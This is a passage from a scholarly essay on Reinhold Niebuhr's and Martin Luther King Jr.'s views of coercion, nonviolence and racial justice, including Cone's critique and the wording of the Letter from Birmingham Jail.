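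He thought much the same of the interracial commissions, in which white and Black leaders met to reduce friction. They tried to win better sanitation, police protection and improved schools without antagonizing white people, but they didn't touch the right to vote or the economic position of Black workers. Niebuhr had chaired Detroit's interracial committee in the 1920s. Its report, which he drafted, attacked unsafe housing, job discrimination and police brutality, according to *Reinhold Niebuhr*. By 1932 he was sure that white Americans would not grant equal rights unless forced to, and said one could speak on this point "with a dogmatism which all history justifies."

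Niebuhr thought armed revolt was equally hopeless. Black Americans made up about a tenth of the population in 1930. Even in Mississippi, where they were about half, white people controlled the police, the courts and the militia. He expected a revolt to inflame the prejudices of ignorant white people and end in catastrophe. He also thought better education would not remove the danger, because white people with an economic interest in the system would resist even if they fully understood it.

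Niebuhr proposed boycotts of banks that discriminated against Black borrowers, stores that took Black customers' money but would not employ Black workers, and public service corporations that discriminated. He also suggested that Black citizens refuse to pay taxes in states that spent only a fraction as much on Black children's schooling as on white children's. He thought that if they kept this up with the patience and discipline of Gandhi's followers, they would gain a degree of justice that neither moral suasion nor violence could bring, though he did not promise full equality.

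Twenty-three years later, in December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery stopped riding the city's segregated buses, which a private company ran under a public franchise. The boycott closely matched what Niebuhr had suggested. Scott Paeth, in *Reinhold Niebuhr's Complex Legacy on Race*, calls Niebuhr's analysis "both prudent and prescient," and Gushee also credits him with anticipating the movement's strategy.

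Niebuhr deserves more credit for the reasoning than for the idea. Between 1900 and 1906, Black residents had boycotted segregated streetcars in more than twenty-five southern cities, including Montgomery. In 1929 the *Chicago Whip*, a Black newspaper, began a campaign against stores that would not hire Black workers. Niebuhr mentioned neither and wrote as if he were waiting for someone to begin. The civil rights movement made little use of his tax proposal. Most Black southerners owned little property and paid much of their tax indirectly, through rents and prices, and a state could seize the land of those who did own some.

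Niebuhr also had hope because he believed the "peculiar spiritual gifts" of Black people would enable them to carry out such a campaign. He thought they needed only to combine the aggressiveness of the young with the patience of the old, without the vindictiveness of the young or the lethargy of the old. His claim about spiritual gifts is a racial stereotype that assigns one temperament to some twelve million people. It resembles the picture of the patient, forgiving Black Christian that had long comforted white people who did not want any protest. "Lethargy" was also an unkind word for the caution of people who could be lynched for speaking up.

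The idea did not come only from white writers, though. *Reinhold Niebuhr* traces this part of his thinking to the influence of his friend Howard Thurman, an African American theologian. A related historical claim, that Black churches had taught many of their members to endure suffering without being broken by it, is defensible and can be checked. But Niebuhr's talk of gifts made this capacity sound inherent to the race. His argument didn't need that implication, because resisters can learn discipline, as the volunteers in Birmingham did in their workshops.

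### Whether the argument rules out violence

Niebuhr's case against an armed revolt rested largely on the fact that the oppressed were outnumbered. In his earlier chapter on revolution he had written that if a period of violence could establish a just society and make it last, there was no purely ethical ground for forbidding it. He added that the violence must be as quick as surgery and that healing must follow soon after. His concern for reason and goodwill counts against violence whatever the numbers are, but it is only one consideration among several, so an oppressed group with a good chance of winning a short war could accept all his premises and still decide to fight.

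A committed pacifist will consider this a fatal flaw. Other critics think Niebuhr was too reluctant to follow his own reasoning. Political Theology's *A Response to Scott Paeth's Complication of Reinhold Niebuhr on Race* suggests that he might have advocated a Christian use of force against white supremacy. The essay concedes that such a call could be naive because white supremacists had so much power, but argues that prudence here was indistinguishable from capitulation.

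Niebuhr was surely right not to recommend armed revolt. A white professor in New York who urged Black southerners to take up arms would have been asking them to die to keep his own argument consistent. But he considered only rebellion and nonviolence, leaving out the armed self-defense that many Black families practiced.

A famous case arose in Detroit in 1925, while Niebuhr was a pastor there, after Ossian Sweet, a Black doctor, bought a house in a white neighborhood. Cone recounts that a crowd of hundreds threw rocks and threatened the people inside until Sweet's brother Henry shot and killed a white man. The police charged all eleven occupants with murder. The first jury could not agree on a verdict. At a second trial, of Henry alone, the jury acquitted him after Clarence Darrow argued that Black people had as much right as white people to defend their homes. Being outnumbered nationally,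 though decisive against starting a war, is a much weaker reason not to defend a house.

### James Cone's criticism

The charge of capitulation is more serious when it concerns Niebuhr's conduct and later writings. Cone, who helped found Black liberation theology in the 1960s, made the fullest case for it. He began teaching at Union Theological Seminary in 1969, nine years after Niebuhr retired, and taught a course on him there. Cone never doubted that Niebuhr was a great theologian, but he complained that Niebuhr had "eyes to see" Black suffering without the "heart to feel" it as his own, and so did little about it. Niebuhr put the crucifixion at the center of his theology and lived through decades of lynching, yet never connected the two.

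After Niebuhr left Detroit, two African Americans tried to join Bethel, his former church, and many members objected. The new pastor, Adelbert Helm, insisted on admitting them. Niebuhr criticized Helm's methods, and the congregation dismissed Helm. In a letter to the church council, Niebuhr wrote that no church could bar people of another race without being disloyal to the gospel, but that he had never imagined a fully interracial Bethel and did not think "we are ready for that." He blamed himself as well as the members. Cone found no evidence that Niebuhr had tried to prepare them during his thirteen years as their pastor.

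In the 1930s Niebuhr chaired the board of the Delta Cooperative Farm, where poor Black and white farmers in Mississippi worked together to escape tenant farming. He and his colleagues assured white ministers that the farm would not unnecessarily challenge southern prejudices. Niebuhr called this expediency and thought economic cooperation justified it. On the train home he read in a newspaper about the public hanging of two Black boys, aged sixteen and eighteen. Cone asks why this news alone did not convince Niebuhr that white supremacy had to be confronted without delay.

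This example seems weaker than the one from Bethel. An interracial farm in Mississippi was itself a challenge to segregation, and its members lived among armed neighbors who might have destroyed it. Niebuhr was at least compromising to protect an existing farm.

His advice to others is harder to defend. In 1942, as Paeth recounts, he suggested that Black Americans would do better to accept equal rights in separate army units than to hold out for mixed ones. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1955 that schools should desegregate "with all deliberate speed," he welcomed the phrase because it gave the white South time to adjust. Black people, he wrote, would "have to exercise patience" and trust that history would gradually bring justice. He acknowledged that this advice would not appeal to the victims, but thought it wise. In 1956 he asked for sympathy for white parents anxious about integrated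 schools.

For support, Niebuhr cited the novelist William Faulkner and the newspaper editor Hodding Carter, two Mississippians who favored going slowly. King replied to Faulkner that it is hardly moral to urge patience under an injustice one does not have to endure. Cone believes Niebuhr had influenced this reply.

Niebuhr was also slow to support the kind of campaign he had once called for. His first comment on the Montgomery boycott came in April 1956, months after the boycott began, and *Reinhold Niebuhr* calls the comment "rather tepid." He declined when King asked him to sign a petition urging President Eisenhower to protect Black children integrating southern schools. He told his friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, that such pressure would do more harm than good, and he thought white ministers from the South would be more effective. This refusal is probably the most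 damaging evidence in Cone's case, because King asked only for a signature.

In a September 1963 broadcast, Niebuhr and the novelist James Baldwin discussed the Birmingham church bombing that had killed four girls. They agreed on much, including the failure of the white church, but Baldwin was furious and Niebuhr was calm. When Niebuhr asked whether racial prejudice had aggravated class divisions, Baldwin said that was not his point and that the issue was power. He did not care whether a politician like Senator James Eastland of Mississippi liked him, only that such men had the power to keep him out of a home or a job. Cone remarks that power had been Niebuhr's own theme thirty years earlier.

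In 1986 the theologian Herbert Edwards described a pattern in such episodes. Niebuhr would endorse the aims of the Black movement, then argue in a "realistic" analysis that white power doomed the movement to fail. Next he would look for something the white side might concede, and finally advise patience. By the mid-1950s Niebuhr was doing what he had criticized the interracial commissions for in 1932, asking only for what white people would grant without anger.

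### What can be said for Niebuhr

One possible explanation is that he thought the courts were now supplying the pressure. The Supreme Court had struck down school segregation in 1954, and a court order is a form of coercion. If so, he relied on the courts too heavily, even though he himself wrote in 1955 that a determined minority could make such a ruling ineffective. In 1960 the writer Ralph Lee Smith calculated in *Commentary* that at the previous year's pace it would take four thousand years to integrate the South's Black schoolchildren.

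Niebuhr's record is better than this evidence alone suggests. Cone himself says that Niebuhr was unusually sensitive to racism among white theologians and wrote about it often. Besides chairing the Detroit committee, Niebuhr supported the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union and served on the board of the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which trained labor and later civil rights organizers. Cone's statement that Niebuhr showed little or no interest in talking with Black people about racial justice is also hard to reconcile with Niebuhr's friendship with Thurman.

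Niebuhr became more outspoken in the 1960s. In private he called the 1963 March on Washington "a splendid triumph for the Negroes." In Political Theology's *Class, Race, and Democratic Life*, Daniel Morris concedes most of the criticisms of Niebuhr by Cone and others, but points to his attack on the supporters of Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. Niebuhr charged that southern racists and oil millionaires had profited from American democracy and feared that Black people would profit too. After the urban riots of the later 1960s, he admitted that he had been slow to see how little the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had done for unemployed Black people in northern cities, writing, "One wonders how we slept that long."

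None of his failures shows that a premise of the 1932 argument is false. In one respect they support it, because Niebuhr had said that people find it very hard to feel another group's pain as vividly as their own, and this was true of him too. But they do expose a weakness in how he applied the argument. To choose the least harmful effective method, someone has to judge how much each harm matters. In the 1950s Niebuhr gave great weight to the disquiet of white parents and too little to the harm another ten years of segregation would do to Black children. Paeth similarly suggests that Cone's real question is which people enter into the pragmatic calculation.

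Cone did not think the argument was discredited. He returned to *Moral Man and Immoral Society* after leaving seminary, when the Black freedom struggle had become his main concern, and found its pages on power and self-interest a revelation. They helped him see that moral appeals alone would never persuade white people to give up their supremacy, and he concluded that only Black Power could make them. He wrote his first book, *Black Theology and Black Power* (1969), with Niebuhr in mind. Niebuhr read it and told Union's president that it expressed Black resentment adequately. His more serious objection was that Cone had dismissed the progress of integration.

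## What King accepted and rejected in Niebuhr

King read *Moral Man and Immoral Society* as a student. He accepted most of its politics but rejected its view of agape, the New Testament's word for self-giving love that expects no return. Niebuhr thought agape could guide individuals but could not govern relations between races and classes, and King spent much of the 1950s working out why he disagreed.

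### Crozer seminary

King entered Crozer, a Baptist seminary in Pennsylvania, in 1948. The earliest sign that he knew of Niebuhr is in a class essay, *The Place of Reason and Experience in Finding God*. The essay is mainly about Karl Barth, the Swiss theologian who denied that people could come to know God through reason or experience. King sided with Barth's liberal opponents.

King described his reading in *Pilgrimage to Nonviolence*, a chapter of *Stride Toward Freedom*. At Crozer he heard the pacifist A. J. Muste lecture and was moved, but thought Muste's position impractical. He had also nearly despaired of love as a way to solve social problems. He thought turning the other cheek worked between individuals, but that conflicts between races or nations needed a more realistic approach. This is close to Niebuhr's view, though King says he held it before he read much Niebuhr. Then he heard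 Mordecai Johnson, the president of Howard University, preach about a recent trip to India. He bought half a dozen books on Gandhi, and reading them convinced him that he had been wrong.

King began to read Niebuhr seriously in his last year at Crozer, and by his own account almost accepted everything Niebuhr wrote. Kenneth Smith, who taught him in 1951, remembered him as more resistant, arguing that original sin and an ethic of love as an "impossible possibility" were an inadequate basis for a theory of social change. Smith published this recollection in 1965, when King was world famous, so he may have remembered the objection as sharper than it was.

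A paper from Smith's course criticizes absolute pacifists for ignoring human sinfulness and argues that Gandhi's success against the British is no reason to expect the same reaction from the Russians. Scholars have often attributed it to King, but the King Institute, in *War and Pacifism* (1951), doubts that he wrote it. Students in the course handed out summaries of their talks, and King kept eleven, only two of which have known authors. This one has his handwriting on it, but some of the writing is French verbs. The paper is therefore poor evidence of what King thought, although his later account confirms that he was not yet a pacifist.

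### The Boston essays

King moved to Boston University for his doctorate in 1951. He gave his fullest account of Niebuhr's politics the following May in *Reinhold Niebuhr's Ethical Dualism* (King, 1952). The "dualism" is that, for Niebuhr, individuals should aim at unselfishness but societies should aim at justice, even if their members have to use resistance and coercion to get it. Agape remains the standard by which Christians judge any social arrangement, but groups understand other people's needs too poorly to practice it, and justice is the closest they can come.

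Niebuhr thought that justice requires a balance of power. King explained why with an outline he took from a book by J. Neal Hughley. Every party to a social conflict claims to be right and also wants power, so moral argument alone cannot settle the conflict. A much stronger party imposes its will and never fully considers the weaker party's claims, whereas parties with roughly equal power have to listen to each other. Niebuhr considered such a balance morally inferior to a community of love, but expected people to need it until the end of history.

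King wrote that he found "very little to disagree" with in Niebuhr's analysis of society. But he objected that Niebuhr had not explained how people develop spiritually, or how agape comes to be present in human nature and history. He thought Niebuhr had missed an essential Christian claim, that God's love is available to people now. This claim matters for politics as well as theology, because if agape can change people, a weaker group may hope to change its opponents' attitudes and not only restrain them.

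King took this criticism from a 1945 article by Walter Muelder, the dean of Boston University's School of Theology. The editors of King's papers print the two passages together, and the wording is nearly identical. King credited Muelder for a quotation a few lines later, but not for this passage. Scholars have found similar plagiarism in much of King's graduate work, including his dissertation. The copying makes the essay weak evidence of how King reasoned, but he repeated the objection for years afterward, so he almost certainly believed it. His professor, L. Harold DeWolf, gave the essay an A minus and wished that King had taken the criticism further.

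King discussed Niebuhr's ideas in *The Theology of Reinhold Niebuhr*, which he presented to a student discussion group sometime between April 1953 and June 1954. He praised Niebuhr for correcting liberals who had expected knowledge and decency to keep advancing together, an expectation he thought recent history had discredited. But if good can never triumph over evil in history, he asked, "is there no hope for man?"

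He then described Niebuhr's answer, grace. People who repent receive strength from God, and God accepts their intention to live by love as if they had done so. They are free of guilt "in principle" but never in fact, and remain sinners.

This description makes one of King's later complaints look unfair. In *Stride Toward Freedom* he wrote that Niebuhr was so busy diagnosing the sickness of sin that "he overlooked the cure of grace," but King's own essay says that grace was all-important to Niebuhr. A fairer complaint would be that Niebuhr's kind of grace pardons individuals without curing them, and does even less for groups. A segregationist could repent and be forgiven while his city stayed segregated.

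### The charge of distortion

King's other main objection was to Niebuhr's account of pacifism. He wrote in 1958 that Niebuhr had interpreted pacifism as passive nonresistance "expressing naive trust in the power of love," and he called this a serious distortion. King argued that true pacifism is nonviolent resistance, and that Gandhi had opposed evil as vigorously as any violent rebel, but with love instead of hate.

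The charge misdescribes *Moral Man and Immoral Society*. Niebuhr's ninth chapter depends on the difference between nonresistance and nonviolent resistance, and he criticized Gandhi for blurring it. King evidently knew some of this, because shortly before making the charge he summarized the book as finding only a difference of degree between violent and nonviolent resistance. Niebuhr would not have argued that if he had thought nonviolence meant submission. King's chapter also omits Niebuhr's advice that Black Americans should use boycotts, which is surprising in a book about the Montgomery boycott.

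The charge fits Niebuhr's later work better. In "Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist" (1940), written after Hitler had gone to war, he argued that Jesus taught nonresistance and that the Gospels give no support to nonviolent resistance as a political method. He respected pacifists such as the Mennonites, who accepted this and claimed no political success for their way of life. He was scathing about those who believed that enough love would have softened Hitler, and said that in practice they preferred tyranny to war. A reader who knew Niebuhr mainly from this essay could conclude that he thought consistent pacifists simply gave in.

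Even in 1940, though, Niebuhr distinguished resisting without violence from yielding, in order to deny that pacifists could claim Jesus's authority for resisting. Part of his dispute with King was therefore about which of the two should be called pacifism, and neither man had much to gain from winning that part. The more serious disagreement was over whether the love Jesus taught could direct a political struggle. King believed it could, while Niebuhr believed that anyone who entered such a struggle, even without weapons, had already compromised that love.

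They also differed over opponents who have no conscience. King reported Niebuhr's argument that nonviolence had worked on the British because they had some moral scruples, and that relying on it against a totalitarian state would be irresponsible. He gave no direct answer in 1958. Two years later, in his *Christian Century* essay *Pilgrimage to nonviolence* (King, 1960), he wrote that he had once thought war might be preferable to surrender to such a state, but that nuclear weapons had now ruled war out. The nuclear danger is a good reason to avoid a world war, but it does not show that unarmed people could have stopped Hitler, and King did not say that it did.

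Here King took from Niebuhr mostly a suspicion of pacifists' claims to innocence. He called his own position "realistic pacifism" and described it as the lesser evil in the circumstances, not as a way to avoid sin. In his *Address at the Thirty-sixth Annual Dinner of the War Resisters League* (1959), given that February at a New York dinner in Muste's honor, he told pacifists that believers in nonviolence were often too optimistic about human beings and leaned "unconsciously toward self-righteousness." He thought they would have more appeal if they stopped claiming to be free of the moral dilemmas that everyone else faced.

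### How King joined love to pressure

In his published writing, King settled on a compromise between liberal theology and neo-orthodoxy, the school of Barth and Niebuhr. Liberal theologians had defined people by their capacity for good and the neo-orthodox by their capacity for evil, and King thought each had half the truth. If both halves are true, a privileged group will resist change, but its members may still be persuaded.

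King said it would be nonsense to ask people to feel affection for their oppressors. The love he asked for was agape, which is goodwill toward someone regardless of what that person deserves or offers in return, so loving an enemy is the best test of it. He also described agape as a willingness to go to any length to restore a broken community, and he believed that segregation had broken one, harming Black people and scarring the souls of white people. A Black passenger could therefore wish a segregationist well and still refuse to ride his buses, because ending segregation would be good for both of them.

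Boycotts, on this account, are "merely means to awaken a sense of moral shame in the opponent," and the goal is reconciliation. King did not expect this to happen quickly. He wrote in 1960 that privileged people first react to any demand for freedom with bitterness, even if the demand is nonviolent. Nonviolence first gives the protesters self-respect and courage, and finally stirs the opponent's conscience. In the 1959 address he added that people who suffer voluntarily also win respect "from the uncommitted," which is close to what Niebuhr had said about the neutral community.

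The word "merely" is hard to accept. A boycott takes money from a company whether or not its managers feel ashamed. If shame were the only aim, the protesters could hold a vigil and keep riding. King was often franker. In the same 1959 address he discussed Virginia, where officials had closed schools to avoid integrating them and had just lost in court. He partly credited court orders and the goodwill of white moderates, but insisted that Black Virginians had also needed direct action. He had told his followers not to expect white people to bring the dinner while they brought only the appetite.

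King goes further in some rough notes that the editors attach to his *Pilgrimage to Nonviolence* (1960). He accepts a Christian duty to exercise "constructive compulsion" in a world where fear governs people more than love does. The editors are not certain that he wrote the notes for this essay, and they say he may have borrowed some of the language from a classmate. He left "constructive compulsion" out of the published version.

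King made his clearest statement on coercion at the start of the Montgomery boycott. On the evening of December 5, 1955, he told a crowd at Holt Street Baptist Church that love was not enough and had to be accompanied by justice, which he described as love correcting whatever revolts against love. He said they were using the tools of persuasion but had come to see that they also needed "the tools of coercion." Niebuhr could have agreed with almost all of this, and would have doubted only that white residents of Montgomery would ever experience the correction as love.

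In an August 1967 speech to the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, King still held that love and power belong together. He called power without love "reckless and abusive" and love without power "sentimental and anemic." He argued that people had wrongly treated the two as opposites, so that love came to mean giving up power.

### The worry about the Montgomery boycott

King had already asked himself whether the boycott was ethical. Police arrested Rosa Parks on Thursday, December 1, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white man, and Black leaders called for people to stay off the buses the following Monday. In *Stride Toward Freedom*, King recalls being disturbed that weekend by a newspaper article implying that the boycott copied the White Citizens' Councils. He conceded that the councils used boycotts to deprive people of basic necessities, and that the method could serve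 unchristian ends.

King answered first that the purposes were opposite, since the councils wanted to preserve an injustice and Montgomery's Black residents wanted to end one. He also decided that "boycott" was the wrong word. He reasoned that the residents were withdrawing their cooperation from an evil system, not trying to put the bus company out of business, though the company would suffer because it was part of that system. He remembered reading Thoreau's essay on civil disobedience in college, and from then on he preferred to speak of noncooperation.

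King's answer about purposes is also Niebuhr's, and it is a good one as long as the aim is just. Calling the boycott "noncooperation" accomplishes less, because noncooperation is what Niebuhr meant by nonviolent coercion. King had shown that the boycott was justified coercion, and by Monday evening he was no longer trying to show that it wasn't coercion.

The boycott lasted just over a year and put far more pressure on the bus company than on the officials who defended segregation. Black residents had made up about three quarters of the riders. The company cut routes and raised the fare from ten cents to fifteen. In April 1956, after newspapers misread a Supreme Court ruling, the company told its drivers to stop enforcing segregation, and the city went to court to make them continue. The city also prosecuted King and dozens of others under a 1921 law against boycotts without "just cause."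 Segregated seating ended that December because the Supreme Court upheld a ruling in *Browder v. Gayle*, a separate lawsuit that Black women had brought against the city's bus segregation.

White people in Montgomery showed little sign of shame. Snipers shot at the integrated buses, and in January 1957 bombs damaged several Black churches and the homes of two ministers. King acknowledged in 1960 that many white people in the city were probably still bitter. He had said that conscience would come last, so four years may have been too short a test, but a theory that allows unlimited time is difficult to check. India, his favorite example of success, doesn't settle the question either. After visiting in 1959, he wrote that the hatred which usually follows a violent campaign was "found nowhere" there. Relations between Indians and the British were friendly, but hundreds of thousands of people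 had died in fighting among Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs when Britain partitioned the country in 1947.

### How much King owed to Niebuhr

Several scholars doubt King's account of his own education. In *Stride Toward Freedom*, King traces his ideas mainly to books by Thoreau, the social gospel theologian Walter Rauschenbusch, Marx, Gandhi, Niebuhr and Hegel. He mentions Johnson's sermon but not the Black church as an institution. Keith Miller, who studied King's sources in *Voice of Deliverance* (1992), argues that the church had given King nearly all of these ideas before he reached Crozer. Miller thinks King didn't need Niebuhr to cure him of optimism, because Black southerners met collective evil every day. Richard Lischer, in *The Preacher King* (1995), suggests that Niebuhr was so dominant in American theology that King felt obliged to add him to the account afterward.

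In *Martin & Malcolm & America* (1991), Cone argues that King's hope for an end to racism came more from the Black church and the integrationist tradition than from any white thinker. Elsewhere, Cone readily grants that King learned much from Niebuhr.

The texts give the doubters a good deal of support. King wrote in 1960 that he had once been absolutely convinced of people's natural goodness. Yet in the 1958 chapter he recalls that as a boy he passed places where mobs had lynched Black people, watched the Ku Klux Klan at night, saw police brutality, and came "perilously close to resenting all White people." He must already have known that groups behave badly before he read Niebuhr. King also wrote the account partly in other people's words. A well-known line about religion that ignores the slums closely follows the preacher Harry Emerson Fosdick, and some of the material on Gandhi probably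 came from a speech by the lawyer Harris Wofford. King stressed Christianity as the motive of the Montgomery movement after a former professor, George Kelsey, suggested it.

Experience and advisers, as well as books, made King nonviolent. In 1956, he applied for a license to carry a gun (Common Dreams, 2014). The King Institute's *Nonviolence* credits two pacifists who came to Montgomery, Bayard Rustin and Glenn Smiley, with guiding him toward his eventual decision to do without armed bodyguards. King said that the boycott had clarified his thinking about nonviolence more than all his reading had.

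But Lischer's explanation can't account for the student essays, which King wrote before he had a public reputation to protect. King also didn't abandon Niebuhr after the 1958 book came out. The King Institute notes that he described Gandhian nonviolence as "a Niebuhrian stratagem of power." According to a King Institute record, he redrafted the *Pilgrimage* essay, with its passage on Niebuhr, for a book of sermons between July 1962 and March 1963. He had therefore worked on that passage within months of citing Niebuhr in the Birmingham jail, where he had few books.

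The best evidence is another Crozer essay, "How Modern Christians Should Think of Man," from the winter of 1949–50. King wrote that he leaned sometimes toward liberalism and sometimes toward a mild neo-orthodoxy. He thought the neo-orthodox leaning might come from his experience of "a vicious race problem" in the South, which had made it hard for him to believe in the essential goodness of human beings. He also traced part of his liberalism to the South, where he had seen race relations gradually improve.

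Miller is probably right about where King learned that collective evil is real. Niebuhr gave King an explanation of it, in terms that white ministers respected and could not easily dismiss as Black resentment. He also gave King the argument about balances of power, which a person could live under segregation for years without formulating. King's printed account exaggerates how much reading Niebuhr changed him, but he did use Niebuhr's ideas and continued to do so.

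### Niebuhr's judgment of King

Niebuhr had kept his distance from King in the 1950s, but he later praised him repeatedly. In the 1963 broadcast with Baldwin, he called King "one of the great Americans of our day." He also restated his old reservation, saying that Black and white people do not love each other collectively, and so "love is the motive, but justice is the instrument." King would have accepted justice as the instrument, but not the idea that love could never become one, since he had spent years arguing that nonviolent resistance was love put into practice.

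Before the Selma march in 1965, Niebuhr sent King a telegram hoping for a massive demonstration by "all the citizens with conscience" in support of the right to vote. On April 4, 1967, King condemned the war in Vietnam in *Beyond Vietnam*, an address at Riverside Church in New York. Many newspapers and some civil rights leaders told him to keep to civil rights. Clergy and Laymen Concerned About Vietnam, an antiwar organization, printed the address in a pamphlet of speeches by King, Bennett and colleagues (1967), with a foreword by Niebuhr. Niebuhr defended King's right to speak. He had also come to oppose the war, and admitted that he feared he was ashamed of his country for the first time.

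Niebuhr opposed this war, but in the foreword he described himself as an opponent of pacifism. He still considered King's conception of nonviolent resistance to evil a real contribution to the country's moral and political life. He had recommended the method to Black Americans in 1932, so he could praise it without sharing King's belief that it would eventually change white people's hearts.

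## The claim that privileged groups seldom yield voluntarily

Niebuhr and King disagreed about love, but they agreed that privileged groups seldom yield without pressure. In the *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King wrote that privileged groups "seldom" give up their privileges voluntarily and, two sentences later, that the oppressor "never" gives freedom voluntarily. It matters which claim his case for marching in Birmingham depends on, because "seldom" allows for many exceptions, while a single one would refute "never."

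### How the wording changed

Several versions of the Letter circulated in 1963. In May the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, printed 50,000 pamphlet copies of King's *Letter from Birmingham City Jail* (1963). King then edited some of the text for later printings. The Letter ran on May 27 in *Christianity and Crisis*, a journal Niebuhr had helped found, and on June 12 in *The Christian Century*. In *MLK's manifesto*, Westbrook (2013) calls the *Century* the first large-circulation magazine to publish the Letter in full. When King put it in his book *Why We Can't Wait* (1964), he said he had polished the prose but left it "in substance unaltered."

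His description is accurate for this passage. In the *Century*, King called it "a historical fact" that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily. In the book, "a historical" becomes "an historical," and the rest of the passage, including the words credited to Niebuhr, is the same.

An earlier revision had changed more of the wording. In the older text that *The Atlantic Monthly* printed in August 1963, King calls history "the long and tragic story" of privileged groups seldom giving up their privileges, and he cites Niebuhr as a reminder that groups "are" more immoral than individuals. The *Century* printed "tend to be." The older wording is closer to Niebuhr, who wrote in the introduction to *Moral Man and Immoral Society* that "every human group" shows more unrestrained egoism than its members do in their personal relationships. The revised wording is easier to defend,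 because some groups, such as a monastery or a relief agency, hold their members to a higher standard than most members would meet alone.

All these texts use "seldom," but King had earlier been less careful. In *The Birth of a New Nation*, a sermon he gave in Montgomery after attending Ghana's independence celebrations, King (1957) said that "privileged classes never give up their privileges without strong resistance." He could have meant resistance by the oppressed or by the privileged, but either way he allowed no exceptions. He told the congregation not to go home thinking that the city commission would eventually work things out for them.

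"Seldom" and "never" don't have to conflict in the Letter. King offers "seldom" as a fact of history and "never" as something Black Americans know "through painful experience." Freedom is also more than any single privilege, so a merchant might open his lunch counter to Black customers and still oppose their right to vote.

Taken literally, though, "never" is too strong even by the Letter's own examples. In the first version, which survives in an abridgment titled *Letter from a Birmingham Jail* (King, 1963), King commended Alabama's Catholic leaders for integrating Spring Hill College, a private Jesuit school in Mobile, which no court had ordered them to do. He also thanked Earl Stallings, one of the eight clergymen, for welcoming Black worshippers to his church the previous Sunday. The visitors came as part of the campaign, which makes this a weaker exception, but Stallings could have turned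 them away, as other white churches did. King then wrote that "few members" of an oppressing race can understand the yearnings of the people it has oppressed, and he named several white southern writers who did.

### Tension and the word "wait"

King defended the demonstrations as a way to bring about negotiations after earlier talks had failed. City officials had refused to bargain in good faith, and the merchants had broken their promise to remove the racial signs. King says in the *Century* that the signs remained, but in the book he says that a few came down briefly and went back up, which suggests that some merchants complied only while they expected trouble.

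King wrote that direct action creates "tension," and he compared this to the way Socrates unsettled people so that they would examine their beliefs. The comparison covers only part of what a sit-in does, because a sit-in also costs merchants business. The organizers scheduled the campaign for Easter, the busiest shopping season after Christmas, to put pressure on the merchants. King called the boycott a "by-product" of direct action, which understates its role in the planning. Westbrook is right to read the passage as a defense of coercive force as well as moral suasion.

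Later in the Letter, King says that protesters do not create tension but only bring hidden tension to the surface. This is consistent with his earlier claim that direct action creates tension if "tension" refers to two things. Black residents had been angry and injured long before the protests of April 1963, but the protesters did create the merchants' losses. The burden of segregation had fallen almost entirely on its victims, and the campaign shifted some of it to the beneficiaries.

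King's reply to the advice to wait also concerns who is harmed by waiting. A white Texan had written to him that Black people would get equal rights eventually but that he might be in "too great a religious hurry." King answered that time is neutral and cures nothing by itself, and that people of ill will had so far used it better than people of good will. The people who recommended waiting also did not suffer the harm it caused. The *Century*'s editors recognized this in the late 1950s, when they still counseled moderation. In a passage Westbrook quotes, they admitted that asking for time to educate white Americans meant asking Black Americans for more patience with "the insufferable."

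King accepted some delays. The organizers had put off the campaign twice, for the mayoral election in March and the runoff in April, so that the protests would not confuse the issue. Those delays had a purpose and an end date. The clergymen asked Black residents to wait without saying for how long, and in King's experience "Wait" had "almost always" meant "Never."

### What follows from "seldom"

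Most of this argument needs only the weaker word, "seldom," and some of it needs no generalization about history. If Birmingham's merchants broke their word and its officials would not talk, that is a good reason to put pressure on them, whatever privileged groups do elsewhere. The generalization adds a presumption that the broken promise was ordinary behavior for a group in the merchants' position, and that replacing Connor with a gentler segregationist was therefore unlikely to change much.

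The claim that privileged groups seldom yield voluntarily is also enough to answer the advice to wait, even if some groups do yield. Suppose that white leaders in one southern city out of ten would desegregate the stores within a year out of goodwill. A movement that waits everywhere gains nothing in the other nine cities and leaves their Black residents under segregation for another year. Protesting everywhere may irritate the leaders of the tenth city and delay desegregation there, but it is still the better policy unless it does more harm in that city than good in the other nine. This assumes that protest works reasonably often, which is a separate question.

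The fact that a privileged group yielded shows that pressure made it yield only if such groups never yield voluntarily. King comes close to making this inference when he says that the movement had not made "a single gain" without determined legal and nonviolent pressure. That may well be true, but the movement was suing or protesting somewhere nearly all the time, so even a gain with another cause would have come during some pressure. A historian has to look at each case to know what pressure achieved.

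The claim that privileged groups never yield voluntarily would also justify treating every friendly offer as a trick, and King did not act as if he believed that. He put negotiation before direct action. If oppressors never yielded to talk, negotiation would be mostly a formality, though a refusal on record would still help persuade onlookers. King also hoped that Boutwell would be reasonable, if only under pressure, and he appealed at some length to the clergymen's good will.

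### Niebuhr's dogmatism and Douglass's demand

Niebuhr was less guarded in 1932. He wrote that white Americans would not grant Black Americans equal rights unless forced to, and that one could say so "with a dogmatism which all history justifies." This was a prediction about one group, so it could be true even if other groups sometimes yield. It held up well. White southerners gave up legal segregation only after decades of lawsuits, protests, federal legislation and, in a few places, the use of soldiers.

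The appeal to "all history" is harder to accept. Niebuhr made the general claim in his introduction, writing that when collective power exploits the weak, "it can never be dislodged unless power is raised against it." Even the record of white Americans has exceptions of a sort. In 1780 Pennsylvania's all-white legislature voted to abolish slavery gradually, and no slave revolt forced it to. But the law freed nobody at once. Children born to enslaved mothers after it passed had to serve their mothers' owners until they were twenty-eight. Niebuhr might have expected this kind of exception, since the terms cost the owners about as little as possible.

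Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the best-known Black abolitionist, made this point in a speech in Canandaigua, New York, in August 1857. "Power concedes nothing without a demand," he said. "It never did and it never will." He added that the amount of injustice people suffer depends on how much they will quietly submit to.

Douglass's "never" is more defensible than Niebuhr's because Douglass claims less. A demand can be a petition or a speech, and he said in the same address that the struggle might be moral, physical or both. Someone can grant a demand voluntarily, as an employer does who hears a complaint, decides it is fair and raises wages. So even if Douglass is right that the powerful concede nothing until somebody demands it, it doesn't follow that they concede nothing until somebody coerces them. King likewise says that the oppressed must demand freedom,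 but he adds that the oppressor never gives it voluntarily.

### Emancipation in the British colonies

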